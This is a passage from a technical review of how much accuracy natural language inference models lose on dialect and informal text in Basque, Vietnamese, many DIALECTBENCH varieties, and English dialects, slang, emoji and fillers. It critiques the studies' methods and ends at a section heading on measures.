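With each kind of text, the largest model had the smallest gap, always under one point. The large model trained on standard text reached 74.05% on dialect, slightly above the best result for XLM-RoBERTa. Azurmendi and colleagues used the 894-item version with repeated sentences, so the gaps they report are probably too small as well. Adding a point or so, as in the two Basque corrections above, would still leave the large models with fairly small losses.

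### Prompted models

Bengoetxea and colleagues gave the same items to Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024, with five prompts. The instructions and solved examples were in English, whatever the language of the test. Two "label" prompts asked for a label, and two "question" prompts asked whether the sentences were "entailed, contradicted or undetermined to each other". The "chain" prompt was a longer chain-of-thought prompt that also included examples.

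| Model and prompt | Standard Basque | Dialect Basque | Basque gap | Spanish gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label, no examples | 38.81 | 33.78 | 5.03 | 3.54 |
| Llama, label, examples | 56.68 | 48.66 | 8.02 | 0.16 |
| Llama, question, no examples | 39.61 | 31.54 | 8.07 | 7.89 |
| Llama, question, examples | 58.61 | 50.11 | 8.50 | 1.45 |
| Llama, chain | 60.71 | 49.22 | 11.49 | 1.77 |
| Gemma, label, no examples | 64.90 | 57.61 | 7.29 | 1.13 |
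| Gemma, label, examples | 66.67 | 60.96 | 5.71 | 0.32 |
| Gemma, question, no examples | 65.70 | 57.49 | 8.21 | 1.12 |
| Gemma, question, examples | 68.28 | 61.52 | 6.76 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, chain | 66.99 | 58.05 | 8.94 | 2.41 |

In Basque, Llama lost an average of 8.2 points and Gemma lost 7.4, more than twice the average for the encoders. In Spanish, they lost 3.0 and 1.3. Both models also had less accuracy to lose in Basque because they scored lower on the standard items.

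The prompt affected the gap considerably. Llama's Basque gap was 5.0 points with one wording and 11.5 with another. The smallest gap is the least informative because Llama had little accuracy to lose. The prompt behind it listed the three labels without explaining the task. Llama scored 38.81% on standard Basque with that prompt, only about five points above random guessing, and fell to roughly the level of guessing on dialect.

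Examples and explanations raised Llama's score on both versions, but more on standard Basque. The chain prompt raised it from 38.81% to 60.71% on the standard items and from 33.78% to 49.22% on the dialect ones. Because a better prompt can widen the gap in this way, someone choosing a prompt for dialect speakers should compare dialect scores. For Llama, the choice would be the question prompt with examples, which scored slightly higher than the chain prompt on dialect but about two points lower on standard Basque.

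The gap between standard and dialect accuracy means little when a model cannot do the task, as results from the smaller versions of these models show. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on dialect than on standard Basque with three of the five prompts. With the question prompt and no examples, it got 7.05% of the standard items right and 14.33% of the dialect ones. Both scores are far below chance, so the higher dialect score is not evidence that the model reads dialect well. Gemma 2 9B did understand some Basque. With the simplest prompt, it scored 61.19% on the standard items and lost 7.7 points on dialect.

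On the rewritten Spanish items, Llama 70B, a prompted model, scored 75.52% with the chain prompt, compared with 73.72% for the best encoder. On dialect Basque, the best encoder in the study scored 73.21%, almost 12 points above the best prompted model's 61.52%. The encoders had been fine-tuned on 392,000 labelled pairs, while the prompted models saw at most three examples.

Bengoetxea and colleagues attribute the small Spanish losses to the large amount of Spanish in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the Spanish rewrites were also closer to the standard. They needed fewer character edits, and more than a quarter were general rewrites. Both factors favoured Spanish, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a model's familiarity with a language from the effect of the amount of rewriting. Accuracy also differed between Spanish varieties and was lower on those whose speakers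 had respelled words.

### Is Western Basque the hardest dialect?

Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that encoders do particularly badly on Western Basque and link this to how far the dialect is from standard Basque. The accuracy figures for each dialect partly support this claim. The table below also includes the three large encoders from Azurmendi and colleagues.

| Model | Western | Central | Navarrese |
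|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, model transfer | 71.25 | 67.17 | 71.43 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-train | 73.75 | 74.45 | 71.43 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, translate-test | 71.67 | 72.42 | 74.60 |
| mDeBERTa, model transfer | 62.08 | 70.90 | 60.32 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-train | 66.25 | 72.59 | 66.67 |
| mDeBERTa, translate-test | 69.58 | 71.40 | 73.02 |
| BERnaT, standard text | 72.50 | 75.47 | 69.84 |
| BERnaT, diverse text | 58.75 | 64.64 | 61.90 |
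| BERnaT, both | 72.08 | 75.13 | 66.67 |

Models scored lower on Western than on Central in eight of the nine rows. The exception is XLM-RoBERTa with model transfer, which scored four points higher on Western. With the same training, mDeBERTa scored almost nine points lower on Western. Western had the lowest score of the three dialects in only four rows, and Navarrese had the lowest in another four.

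Navarrese has 63 items, apparently built on 21 premises, so one item changes its score by 1.6 points. Western has 240. The paper gives 592 for Central, but 591 fits both the total of 894 and the published percentages.

Even eight rows out of nine are weak evidence, because every model read the same items and the dialects mostly contain different sentences. If the Western speakers happened to receive harder premises, every model would score lower on Western even if dialect had no effect. Measuring the loss from dialect requires each model's accuracy on the standard versions of those sentences, which is missing. A model that scored 72% on both the Western items and their standard counterparts would have lost no accuracy to dialect.

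In the one direct comparison, which is small, two Western and two Central speakers rewrote the same ten sentences, giving 60 items per dialect. Bengoetxea and colleagues removed first the Western and then the Central versions from the full set and measured accuracy on what remained. Accuracy on the removed items can be calculated from these totals. XLM-RoBERTa with translate-train got about 74% of the Western items right and 80% of the Central ones. Gemma 2 27B got 72% of the Western and 68% of the Central. So the encoder did worse on Western, by about four items, and the prompted model did slightly worse on Central, by about two.

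The link to distance from the standard is also uncertain. The Western rewrites needed the most character edits in the 2025 set, but the fewest of the three dialects in the 2026 set from Bengoetxea and colleagues, which was written by different people. The order seems to depend on the writers at least as much as on the dialects. Western may well be harder than Central for encoders, but these results do not show that it is.

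### Six varieties of Vietnamese

In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rewrite every item in every variety, so that all varieties were compared on the same items. Their benchmark, VialectBench, covers four tasks with 100 items each. The NLI items come from ViANLI, a set based on Vietnamese news articles and designed to be difficult for models. The speakers rewrote only the hypothesis and left the premise in standard Vietnamese.

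The writers were native speakers or long-term residents of the six regions. To join, each had to pass a trial in which reviewers judged that at least 90% of their rewrites kept the meaning. Tran and colleagues used a dialect dictionary to pick sentences with many words that vary by region, rather than sampling at random, so the accuracy gaps may be larger than on ordinary text.

The ten prompted models tested were an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and nine models with at most nine billion parameters each. With 100 items, one percentage point of accuracy is one item.

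| Version of the hypothesis | GPT-4o | Average of ten models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74 | 50.4 | |
| Northern | 76 | 51.9 | −1.5 |
| Thanh Hoa | 71 | 48.8 | 1.6 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 70 | 49.0 | 1.4 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 69 | 46.2 | 4.2 |
| South-Central | 72 | 49.8 | 0.6 |
| Southern | 69 | 48.0 | 2.4 |

The average gap across the six varieties was 1.45 points. Two models lower this average, but their results don't show that they handle dialect well. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored exactly 33% on all seven versions, as if it always gave the same label. Vistral 7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, scored between 17% and 21%, well below chance. Tran and colleagues required answers in a fixed computer-readable format, so some of Vistral's errors may have been formatting failures. Without these two models, the average gap is 1.75 points.

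On NLI, GPT-4o lost an average of 2.8 points, tying with Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B for the largest average loss, but it was still the most accurate model on every version. Tran and colleagues call it the most stable model, which is true across all four tasks, where it lost about one point on average. The largest single drop on NLI was Gemma 3 4B's, from 55% to 45% on the variety spoken from Quang Binh to Hue.

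The Northern rewrites serve as a control because they went through the same process as the others but differ little from standard written Vietnamese, which is close to the Northern variety. No model lost accuracy on them, and eight of the ten gained one or two points, so rewriting by itself does not seem to lower scores. GPT-4o loses four to seven points on the other five varieties when the baseline is the Northern version instead of the standard one.

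The losses also don't come from longer sentences, since the rewritten NLI hypotheses had on average 99.8% as many space-separated units as the originals. But they were less predictable. Tran and colleagues measured this as perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text. A rewritten hypothesis had on average 2.2 times the perplexity of its standard version.

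Across all four tasks, the perplexity ratio ranged from 0.93 for Northern to 3.3 for the Quang Binh to Hue variety. These two also had the best and worst NLI results, but the varieties in between rank differently on the two measures. Southern, for example, had the second-lowest ratio, 1.5, but the second-largest NLI gap. Perplexity was calculated with Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored 33% throughout, and different varieties may be predictable for other models.

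### Did the Vietnamese rewrites keep their meaning?

Two reviewers checked each of the 2,400 rewrites in the four tasks.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it keep the meaning? | 72.1% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Does it sound like the dialect? | 58.4% | 36.6% | 5.0% |
| Does it follow the instructions? | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.5% |

About 156 of the rewrites (6.5%) lost their meaning. Tran and colleagues say that disagreements were adjudicated, but they do not say whether anyone corrected or replaced the flagged rewrites. The finished benchmark contains as many rewrites as were reviewed, so none seem to have been dropped without a replacement.

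If the flagged rewrites stayed in unchanged, they could account for the entire NLI gap. Suppose that 6.5% of the NLI hypotheses now have a different correct label, and that a model with accuracy *a* understands them as well as any others. On these items it gives the new correct label with probability *a*. If its errors are split evenly between the other two labels, it gives the old label with probability (1 − *a*)/2. The answer key still has the old label, so the model's measured accuracy falls by

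0.065 × (*a* − (1 − *a*)/2)

For the average model, with *a* = 0.504, the calculated gap is 1.7 points, slightly more than the measured 1.45. For GPT-4o, with *a* = 0.74, the calculated gap is 4.0 points, compared with a measured 2.8.

This is close to a worst case, since many changes of meaning leave the label intact. A hypothesis changed from three injured people to four, for example, may be neutral both times. But the calculation ignores the 21.4% of rewrites that only partly kept their meaning, some of which could also have changed labels. The 6.5% covers all four tasks, so the share for NLI alone could be higher or lower.

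The Northern results are somewhat reassuring, because those scores should also have fallen if damaged labels were common in every variety. Damaged labels could still be concentrated in the varieties furthest from the standard, where exact equivalents are harder to find. Ratings for each variety and task would help settle this, but Tran and colleagues published only the overall figures. Having speakers relabel the 600 rewritten NLI items would be better still, and would be a modest job.

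NLI had the smallest average gap of the four tasks. Scores fell by 2.6 points on multiple-choice questions, 2.1 on emotion recognition and 5.2 on question answering, although question answering used a different score based on word overlap with the correct answer. A question-answering model has to find the passage in a standard text that answers a dialect question, while an NLI model only has to choose one of three labels and can sometimes choose correctly even after misreading a word.

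Average gaps also understate how many new errors a dialect speaker would meet, because items that models got right only in dialect offset some of those errors. Tran and colleagues counted harmful flips, meaning items that a model answered correctly in the standard version and wrongly in the dialect version. In the four Central varieties, which run from Thanh Hoa to the South-Central coast, 6.5% of items across all tasks were harmful flips, while the average gap was only 3.9 points.

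### Translated dialect tests

*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) has the widest coverage, with tests in 281 language varieties. Its NLI part covers 38 varieties in 15 groups of related languages and dialects. Faisal and colleagues translated the English XNLI test set into each variety rather than having speakers rewrite standard items. They call the result "translate-test", although the models read the translated text directly, without translation back into English.

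They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on English and tested them in the other varieties. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies above. XLM-RoBERTa averaged 62.5 and mBERT, an older encoder, averaged 56.9. The better result for each variety averaged 64.2, ranging from 34.6 for Southern Sotho to 83.4 for English.

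The 49-point difference between English and Southern Sotho is between two unrelated languages, each with its own written standard, so it doesn't measure a dialect gap. Comparisons between varieties in the same group are more relevant here. Faisal and colleagues found the largest differences among the Kurdish varieties, with models scoring highest on Northern Kurdish. But these varieties differ in script as well as dialect, since Northern Kurdish mostly uses the Latin alphabet and Central Kurdish uses a form of the Arabic one.

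The size of a gap can depend heavily on the baseline. Faisal and colleagues, who report losses as a share of the baseline score, also tested topic classification on the same 38 varieties, again with models fine-tuned on English. F1 scores were on average 22.4% lower than in English but only 12.5% lower than in the main variety of each group, so much of the apparent loss came from comparing different languages.

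Translation also makes DIALECTBENCH scores harder to interpret. A poor score may mean that the model cannot read the variety or that the translation is bad, and translations are likely to be worst in varieties with little written text. The Southern Sotho score of 34.6 is about what guessing would give on three equally common labels. DIALECTBENCH is therefore useful for finding varieties that need attention, but the Basque and Vietnamese sets are better for measuring how much accuracy models lose.

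### Which models these results cover

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Faisal and colleagues used encoders from 2019 or earlier for NLI, and Bengoetxea and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. The newest encoders are those of Azurmendi and colleagues, from December 2025. Tran and colleagues ran a 2024 version of GPT-4o in July 2026, and their newest other model was Gemma 3 4B, from 2025.

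Improvement on standard text is not a reliable measure of improvement on dialect. In Basque, the prompt that gave Llama its highest accuracy on the standard items also gave it the largest gap between standard and dialect items. In Vietnamese, the most accurate model had one of the largest NLI losses. A stronger model could have a smaller gap because its training data included more dialect, or a larger one because it has more correct answers to lose.

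The 2026 Basque set, which Bengoetxea and colleagues published without any model results, would be a good place to check. All its dialect versions contain the same items, so testing a current model on them could also show whether Western is harder than Central, at least as those two writers use the dialects.

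## How much do they lose on English dialects and informal English?

Models lose between almost nothing and 13 percentage points of accuracy on English NLI items, depending mainly on what the rewrite changes. Simple grammar rules and common slang lower accuracy by about a point, and a denser set of dialect rules lowers it by three to six. Replacing nouns with emoji, or ending a sentence with a phrase such as "no cap", can lower an encoder's accuracy by eight or nine points. Computer programs made nearly all of these rewrites, so the figures are better evidence of how models react to particular changes than of what dialect speakers experience.

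### African American English in VALUE

In 2022, Ziems and colleagues applied their VALUE rules to GLUE, a collection of English language tests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder with 125 million parameters, on the standard versions and averaged the results of three training runs. Three GLUE tasks involve inference. MultiNLI has the usual three labels, RTE has two (entailment or not), and in QNLI the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

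| Task | Standard | Grammar rules only | Grammar, words and spelling | Version checked by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |

The full rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.4 on QNLI. Ziems and colleagues report the QNLI loss as 0.9 because they compare the model's score on the rewritten items with the 92.3% that a second model, trained on both standard and rewritten text, scored on the same items. Training on both kinds of text nearly closed the gap on MultiNLI, where the second model scored 83.8% on standard items and 83.6% on rewritten ones.

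Accuracy on RTE rose by 1.4 points. Ziems and colleagues suggest that this is random variation, since RTE has about 2,500 training items, compared with about 100,000 for QNLI. Their other results support this, as accuracy on the standard RTE items varied from 66.4% to 68.9% depending on the training text, a wider range than the supposed gain from dialect.

The version checked by speakers gave the lowest MultiNLI score, 1.5 points below the score on standard English. But it has fewer than half as many items, and Ziems and colleagues do not give the model's accuracy on the standard English versions of those items. The extra loss could come from more natural dialect or from the selected items being harder.

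As with Vietnamese, the average loss is small even though the models make many new errors. Ziems and colleagues counted these errors when they changed one feature at a time in the MultiNLI hypotheses.

| Change to the hypothesis | Correct answers that became wrong | Items tested |
|---|---|---|
| Verb endings | 2.9% | 1,526 |
| *Been* and *done* | 3.1% | 457 |
| Dropped auxiliary verbs | 4.2% | 1,477 |
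| Dropped *who* or *that* | 5.9% | 324 |
| Words and spelling | 5.9% | 4,902 |
| Double negation | 6.9% | 625 |

New words and spellings alone turned about 290 correct answers into wrong ones, although the full rewrite lowered the total number of correct answers by fewer than 80 out of roughly 9,700 items.

In one double negation error, the premise described cleaning up with "a little soap and water". The model correctly labelled the hypothesis "You don't need any soap for the clean up" a contradiction. When "any soap" became "no soap", it answered entailment, as if the two negatives cancelled out. The program contributed to some of the other errors. For example, it changed "It was the right church" to "It was the rite church", which Ziems and colleagues call unfairly ambiguous because "rite" also means a religious ceremony.

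### Denser rules and human rewrites

In *TADA*, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) tested RoBERTa-base on GLUE tasks rewritten by the larger program, Multi-VALUE. They trained adapters, small modules added to the encoder, only on standard English.

| Variety | MultiNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.2 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| African American | 83.7 | 90.3 | 67.1 |
| Indian | 82.6 | 89.1 | 66.8 |
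| Nigerian | 84.3 | 91.2 | 65.0 |
| Singapore | 81.4 | 87.7 | 63.2 |

On MultiNLI, the model lost between 2.9 points (Nigerian English) and 5.8 points (Singapore English). The RTE losses are less certain because the test set was probably small. The percentages fit the task's usual development set of 277 items, where 3.7 points is about ten items.

In Multi-VALUE, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3.5 points for African American English, more than four times the loss in VALUE. Multi-VALUE doesn't change vocabulary, but it has rules for many more grammatical features, which probably explains most of the difference. The two models were also trained differently, and the one with the larger loss started from a higher score. Even so, VALUE alone is not enough evidence that dialect grammar hardly affects NLI.

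Some dialect rules lower accuracy much more than others. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite several question-answering tests. One of these was BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions about a passage resemble NLI items. With only the questions rewritten, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.8% on African American English and 84.6% on Singapore English.

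Pan and colleagues then examined three rules: *it* for *there* in "there is", a dropped *is* or *are* before a noun phrase, and *y'all* for *you*. On questions that a rule could change, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost with the whole dialect. In the American dialects, the share was 64% to 85%. Dropping *the*, by contrast, rarely lowered accuracy.

Text rewritten by dialect speakers may be harder for models than text converted by rules. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), speakers of African American English rewrote 362 logic problems from FOLIO and LogicBench, along with maths, coding and planning tasks. Average accuracy on the logic problems fell from 76.8% to 70.6%. GPT-4o fell from 93.3% to 93.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.0% to 93.0%. Llama 3.1 70B gained almost 13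 points with a direct prompt but lost one point when asked to reason step by step, so some of these differences depend on the prompt.

Lin and colleagues also added dialect features by rule, but this caused smaller losses than the human rewrites did. They attribute the difference to conversational habits that the rules miss. Another possible cause is that the human rewrites slightly changed the meaning. People who did not speak the dialect checked whether each rewrite kept the essential information, with GPT-4o as a second check, but both could have missed changes that a speaker would notice.

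### VALUE and newer training methods

In *DiaLLM* (July 2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues used VALUE to test three generative models with four to eight billion parameters. They first continued the models' training on about 20 million tokens of text and transcribed speech from 18 national and regional varieties of English. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using standard English examples. The table gives average scores on GLUE and VALUE at each stage.

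| Model | Before: GLUE → VALUE | After varied English | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 56.1 | 59.1 → 50.3 | 64.0 → 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 43.2 | 46.6 → 38.8 | 49.3 → 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 52.8 | 50.6 → 42.3 | 50.8 → 43.7 |

The gap between GLUE and VALUE scores shrank for all three models, but only Qwen improved much on dialect, by 9.5 points. Llama's gap shrank mostly because it did worse on standard English, losing 3.6 points on GLUE while gaining 0.6 on VALUE. Gemma got worse on both benchmarks.

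Painter and colleagues also tried three methods of preference training, in which a model learns to favour some answers over others. Used after ordinary instruction training, these changed the VALUE scores by less than two points. In a separate version of the experiment, they trained the models on Australian, Indian or Northern British English made with Multi-VALUE. One method, direct preference optimization, lowered the VALUE scores of Qwen and Gemma for all three varieties. It raised Llama's scores for all three, although Painter and colleagues describe a consistent tendency to hurt performance.

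These averages cannot be read as losses on NLI. GLUE includes CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, so a dialect rewrite directly affects what the model has to judge. In the results from Held and colleagues, African American English lowered the average over seven tasks by 8.8 points, and CoLA alone accounted for 6.3 of them. VALUE also leaves out one GLUE task, a paraphrase test, so the two averages may cover different tasks. This could partly explain why Qwen scored higher on dialect than on standard English.

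Painter and colleagues give no separate NLI scores, and they note that VALUE does not represent the three varieties they targeted. Their results show that further training can substantially change scores on dialect, but do not measure how much a current model loses on dialect NLI.

### Word endings chosen to cause errors

In an older paper, *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) found a much larger loss. When they changed the inflections of words, such as *take* to *took* or *taking*, the accuracy of BERT-base, an early encoder, fell from 83.44% to 58.70% on MultiNLI.

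The 24.7-point loss is a worst case, because a program called Morpheus searched for the word forms most likely to make BERT fail. Speakers of Singapore English or African American English use some non-standard endings, but they don't choose the ones that cause the most errors. Some of the changed endings may also have altered the meaning enough to change the correct label, which can depend on tense and number.

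Tan and colleagues reduced the loss by splitting each inflected word into its base form and a grammatical marker, so that "took" became "take" plus a symbol for the past tense. The model scored 83.01% on standard text and 76.11% on text altered to mislead it. When they replaced all the markers with a single dummy symbol, so that "took" and "taking" were encoded identically, the score fell to 82.28% on standard text but rose to 80.17% on the altered text.

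BERT therefore needed very little information from word endings to do well on MultiNLI. This helps explain why the verb-ending rule in VALUE caused so few errors. It also suggests that the much larger loss under Morpheus came more from unfamiliar word forms than from missing grammatical information.

### Slang, emoji and filler words

Informal English changes other parts of a sentence. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (April 2026) used a program to make three kinds of change to the SNLI and MultiNLI validation sets, which have about 9,800 items each.

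| Change | Sentences affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | Premise and hypothesis | "going to call my friend" becomes "gonna call my homie" |
| Emoji | Premise and hypothesis | In "A man is running in the park", emoji replace "man", "running" and "park" |
| Filler | Hypothesis only | "Boys play football" becomes "Boys play football deadass" |

The program made every replacement on its slang and emoji lists. Emoji replaced an average of 3.2 words per SNLI item. The program also added one filler to each hypothesis, chosen at random from nine, including "no cap", "tbh" and "lowkey". A fourth version combined all three changes.

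Aluguvelly fine-tuned two encoders, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million), on standard text. GPT-4o-mini was instead prompted zero-shot for a one-word label.

| Test set | Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | ELECTRA | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
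| SNLI | GPT-4o-mini | 87.90 | 87.33 | 83.01 | 86.26 | 81.59 |
| MultiNLI | ELECTRA | 81.51 | 80.83 | 80.97 | 75.54 | 76.11 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 90.55 | 90.06 | 89.80 | 87.57 | 87.99 |
| MultiNLI | GPT-4o-mini | 82.55 | 82.55 | 82.36 | 81.85 | 81.53 |

ELECTRA lost 13.2 points on SNLI when the program made all three changes, but only 1.1 with slang alone. It was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on the original items and less accurate on the emoji, filler and combined versions. McNemar's test, which compares two models item by item, indicates that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The older GPT-3.5 scored only 66.65% on the original items and fell to 61.54% with all three changes.

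Replacing words with emoji lowered all three models' accuracy much more on SNLI than on MultiNLI, where the largest loss was under one point. Aluguvelly suggests that a single word matters more in a short photo caption than in MultiNLI's more varied texts. A simpler explanation is that the emoji list covers words such as "man", "dog" and "running", which are more common in captions than in government reports, so many MultiNLI items may have had few emoji or none. Comparing the number of words replaced in each dataset would test this, but Aluguvelly reports that number only for SNLI.

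Encoder size mattered for fillers but not for emoji. On SNLI, RoBERTa lost 3.4 points from fillers and ELECTRA lost 8.9, while both lost about eight from emoji. RoBERTa's original training data may have included more informal writing, as Aluguvelly proposes, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Why emoji and fillers cause different errors

Aluguvelly traces the emoji errors to the tokenizer. ELECTRA's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens does not include the emoji, so its tokenizer replaces each one with the same "unknown" token. This happened in 93.6% of the SNLI emoji items, with an average of 2.9 unknown tokens per item. Slang and fillers produced no unknown tokens.

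Replacing emoji with an unknown token can remove the information that decides the label. For example, the premise might be "A man is sleeping" and the hypothesis "A woman is sleeping", with emoji in place of "man" and "woman". A person can tell the two emoji apart, but ELECTRA receives an unknown token for both. The two sentences become identical, so a contradiction looks like an entailment.

RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, so it can represent any emoji, but it splits them into several pieces. Emoji raised the average number of tokens per word by 16.7%, slang by 3.4% and fillers by 1.8%. RoBERTa lost as much accuracy as ELECTRA, so emoji must also cause errors in ways that don't involve unknown tokens. The pieces still distinguish a man from a woman, but RoBERTa had seen no sentences with emoji during its NLI training.

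Both tokenizers handle the fillers without trouble. According to Aluguvelly, the fillers cause errors because they are absent from the NLI training data, so the models treat them as part of the content. It is hard to believe that every word on the list is absent, since "bet" is common in ordinary speech and MultiNLI includes telephone conversations. It is more plausible that the words never appear in the training data as fillers at the end of a hypothesis.

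ELECTRA's wrong answers on SNLI also differ between the two changes. Each cell below gives the percentages of ELECTRA's answers that were entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order.

| Correct label | With emoji | With a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 85 / 11 / 4 | 71 / 15 / 14 |
| Neutral | 11 / 80 / 9 | 6 / 77 / 17 |
| Contradiction | 10 / 12 / 78 | 2 / 5 / 93 |

Fillers pushed ELECTRA towards contradiction. It gave that answer about 41% of the time with fillers and 30% with emoji, based on averaging the rows, since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI. The wording of the fillers may be one reason, because "no cap" contains "no", which annotators of older test sets often added to make a contradiction, and "deadass" contains "dead". Measuring accuracy separately for each filler would show whether these two caused most of the errors.

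The table only partly supports Aluguvelly's description of the emoji errors as a collapse towards neutral. ELECTRA answered neutral about 34% of the time, almost exactly as often as it should have, and it labelled contradictions as entailment nearly as often as it labelled them neutral. There is no such breakdown for the original items, so it is unclear which of these errors were new.

### What the repairs reveal

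If emoji and fillers cause errors in different ways, different repairs should work for each. Aluguvelly tried two. The first was to add informal copies of some training items, with their labels unchanged. The second was normalization, which turned slang and emoji back into standard words and deleted fillers before the model read the text. These are the results on SNLI:

| Model and repair | Original | Emoji | Filler | All three |
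|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, no repair | 89.07 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| ELECTRA, informal training | 89.41 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA, normalization | 89.05 | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.24 | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa, no repair | 93.12 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| RoBERTa, informal training | 92.94 | 92.74 | 92.91 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa, normalization | 92.97 | 92.70 | 90.63 | 91.02 |
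| RoBERTa, both | 93.00 | 92.87 | 92.89 | 92.88 |

The emoji results are good evidence for the tokenizer explanation. Normalization recovered nearly all of ELECTRA's loss, but informal training recovered less than half, because training cannot restore a word that the tokenizer has erased. For RoBERTa, whose tokenizer keeps the emoji distinct, informal training worked as well as normalization. Aluguvelly writes that normalization is better for emoji with both models and on both test sets. RoBERTa's SNLI scores are an exception, and the tokenizer explanation fits them better than it fits the general rule.

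When fillers were added to the text, informal training removed ELECTRA's whole loss, which fits the idea that the model only needed to learn to ignore these words. Normalization, which was supposed to delete the fillers, recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Every filler in the test came from the program's list, so Aluguvelly's argument that a list cannot cover new fillers does not explain this result. If the program had deleted them all, the text would have been the same as the original, and ELECTRA would have scored about 89% instead of 82.36%. The deletion step probably failed on many items, so this comparison does not show that training works better than deleting fillers.

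With both repairs, ELECTRA recovered almost all of its accuracy on SNLI. On MultiNLI with all three changes, it rose from 76.11% to 82.12%, slightly above its original score. Informal training was less reliable for RoBERTa. The first attempt left the model at 33.82%, no better than guessing, and accuracy improved only after Aluguvelly increased the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

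### Did the informal versions keep their labels?

Aluguvelly argues that the changes preserve meaning by design, so any loss must come from the model. Nobody relabelled the items to check, and the emoji list gives a reason for doubt. It uses one emoji for "man", "boy" and "guy":

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A man is sleeping on a bench. | A boy is sleeping on a bench. | Contradiction |
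| Emoji | A (man emoji) is sleeping on a bench. | A (man emoji) is sleeping on a bench. | Entailment |

Each emoji is a reasonable substitute for the word it replaces, but the contradiction depended on the difference between the two words.

The normalization results suggest that such cases are rare. Normalization always turns this emoji back into "man", so the two sentences are still identical and the old label is still wrong. Even so, RoBERTa scored only 0.27 points lower on normalized emoji text than on normalized original text, and ELECTRA 0.34 points lower. If changed labels caused the whole difference, they would affect about 0.3% to 0.4% of the items. The true share could be somewhat higher, since normalization may have made other items easier, for example by turning both "man" and "guy" into "man". But changed labels could hardly explain a loss of eight points.

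Fillers can also change the meaning. Aluguvelly's glossary defines "lowkey" as "kind of, somewhat" and "highkey" as "very much, definitely". If the premise is "The runner is slightly tired", "The runner is tired" follows, but "The runner is tired highkey" does not.

Informal training cannot rule out this problem. The informal copies kept their original labels, so the model learned to ignore "lowkey" and "highkey", and the answer key doesn't account for those words either. GPT-4o-mini is a better check because it had no such training, and it lost only 1.6 points from fillers on SNLI. By the same reasoning as for the Vietnamese rewrites, that whole loss could be explained if fillers changed the correct label for about 2% of examples. Most of ELECTRA's 8.9-point loss would remain unexplained.

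Aluguvelly thinks the measured losses are probably an upper bound for real use, because the program made every change it could. Few people replace three words per message with emoji or end every statement with a filler. But real messages also contain things the program did not produce, such as several emoji in a row, new slang and typing errors. The figures are therefore closer to an upper bound for these changes than for informal English as a whole.

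### Why grammar and slang cost so little

Most of the grammar rules in VALUE leave the main nouns and verbs recognisable. "She study linguistics" has the same person, activity and subject as "She studies linguistics", and these usually decide whether a hypothesis follows. Rules that affect negation are riskier because a negative word can decide the label by itself. Double negation caused more than twice as many errors per item as changed verb endings. Results from Held and colleagues suggest that small changes can also add up when a program applies many of them to the same sentence.

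Slang replaces content words, but Aluguvelly's list is mostly common forms such as "gonna", "pic" and "homie". The tokenizers can represent them, and they probably appeared often in the models' original training data. The program also changed both the premise and the hypothesis, so a word that appeared in both still matched. Rarer slang, or slang in only one of the sentences, could reduce accuracy more.

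Emoji affect the same kind of words as slang, but in a form that ELECTRA cannot process and that RoBERTa had not learned to use for inference. Fillers leave the original words unchanged but add words to the hypothesis that are not in the premise. The accuracy loss from fillers may come partly from that mismatch, which Aluguvelly could test by adding the same filler to both sentences.

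## How should the drop be calculated, and when is it larger than chance?

Most studies of dialect in NLI report the gap, accuracy on the standard items minus accuracy on the rewritten ones. The gap is easy to read, but it doesn't show how well the model did on the standard items or how many of its answers changed. On a few hundred items, a gap of two or three points can also be due to chance. Researchers need other measures alongside the gap and a significance test suited to matched items.

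### Four measures

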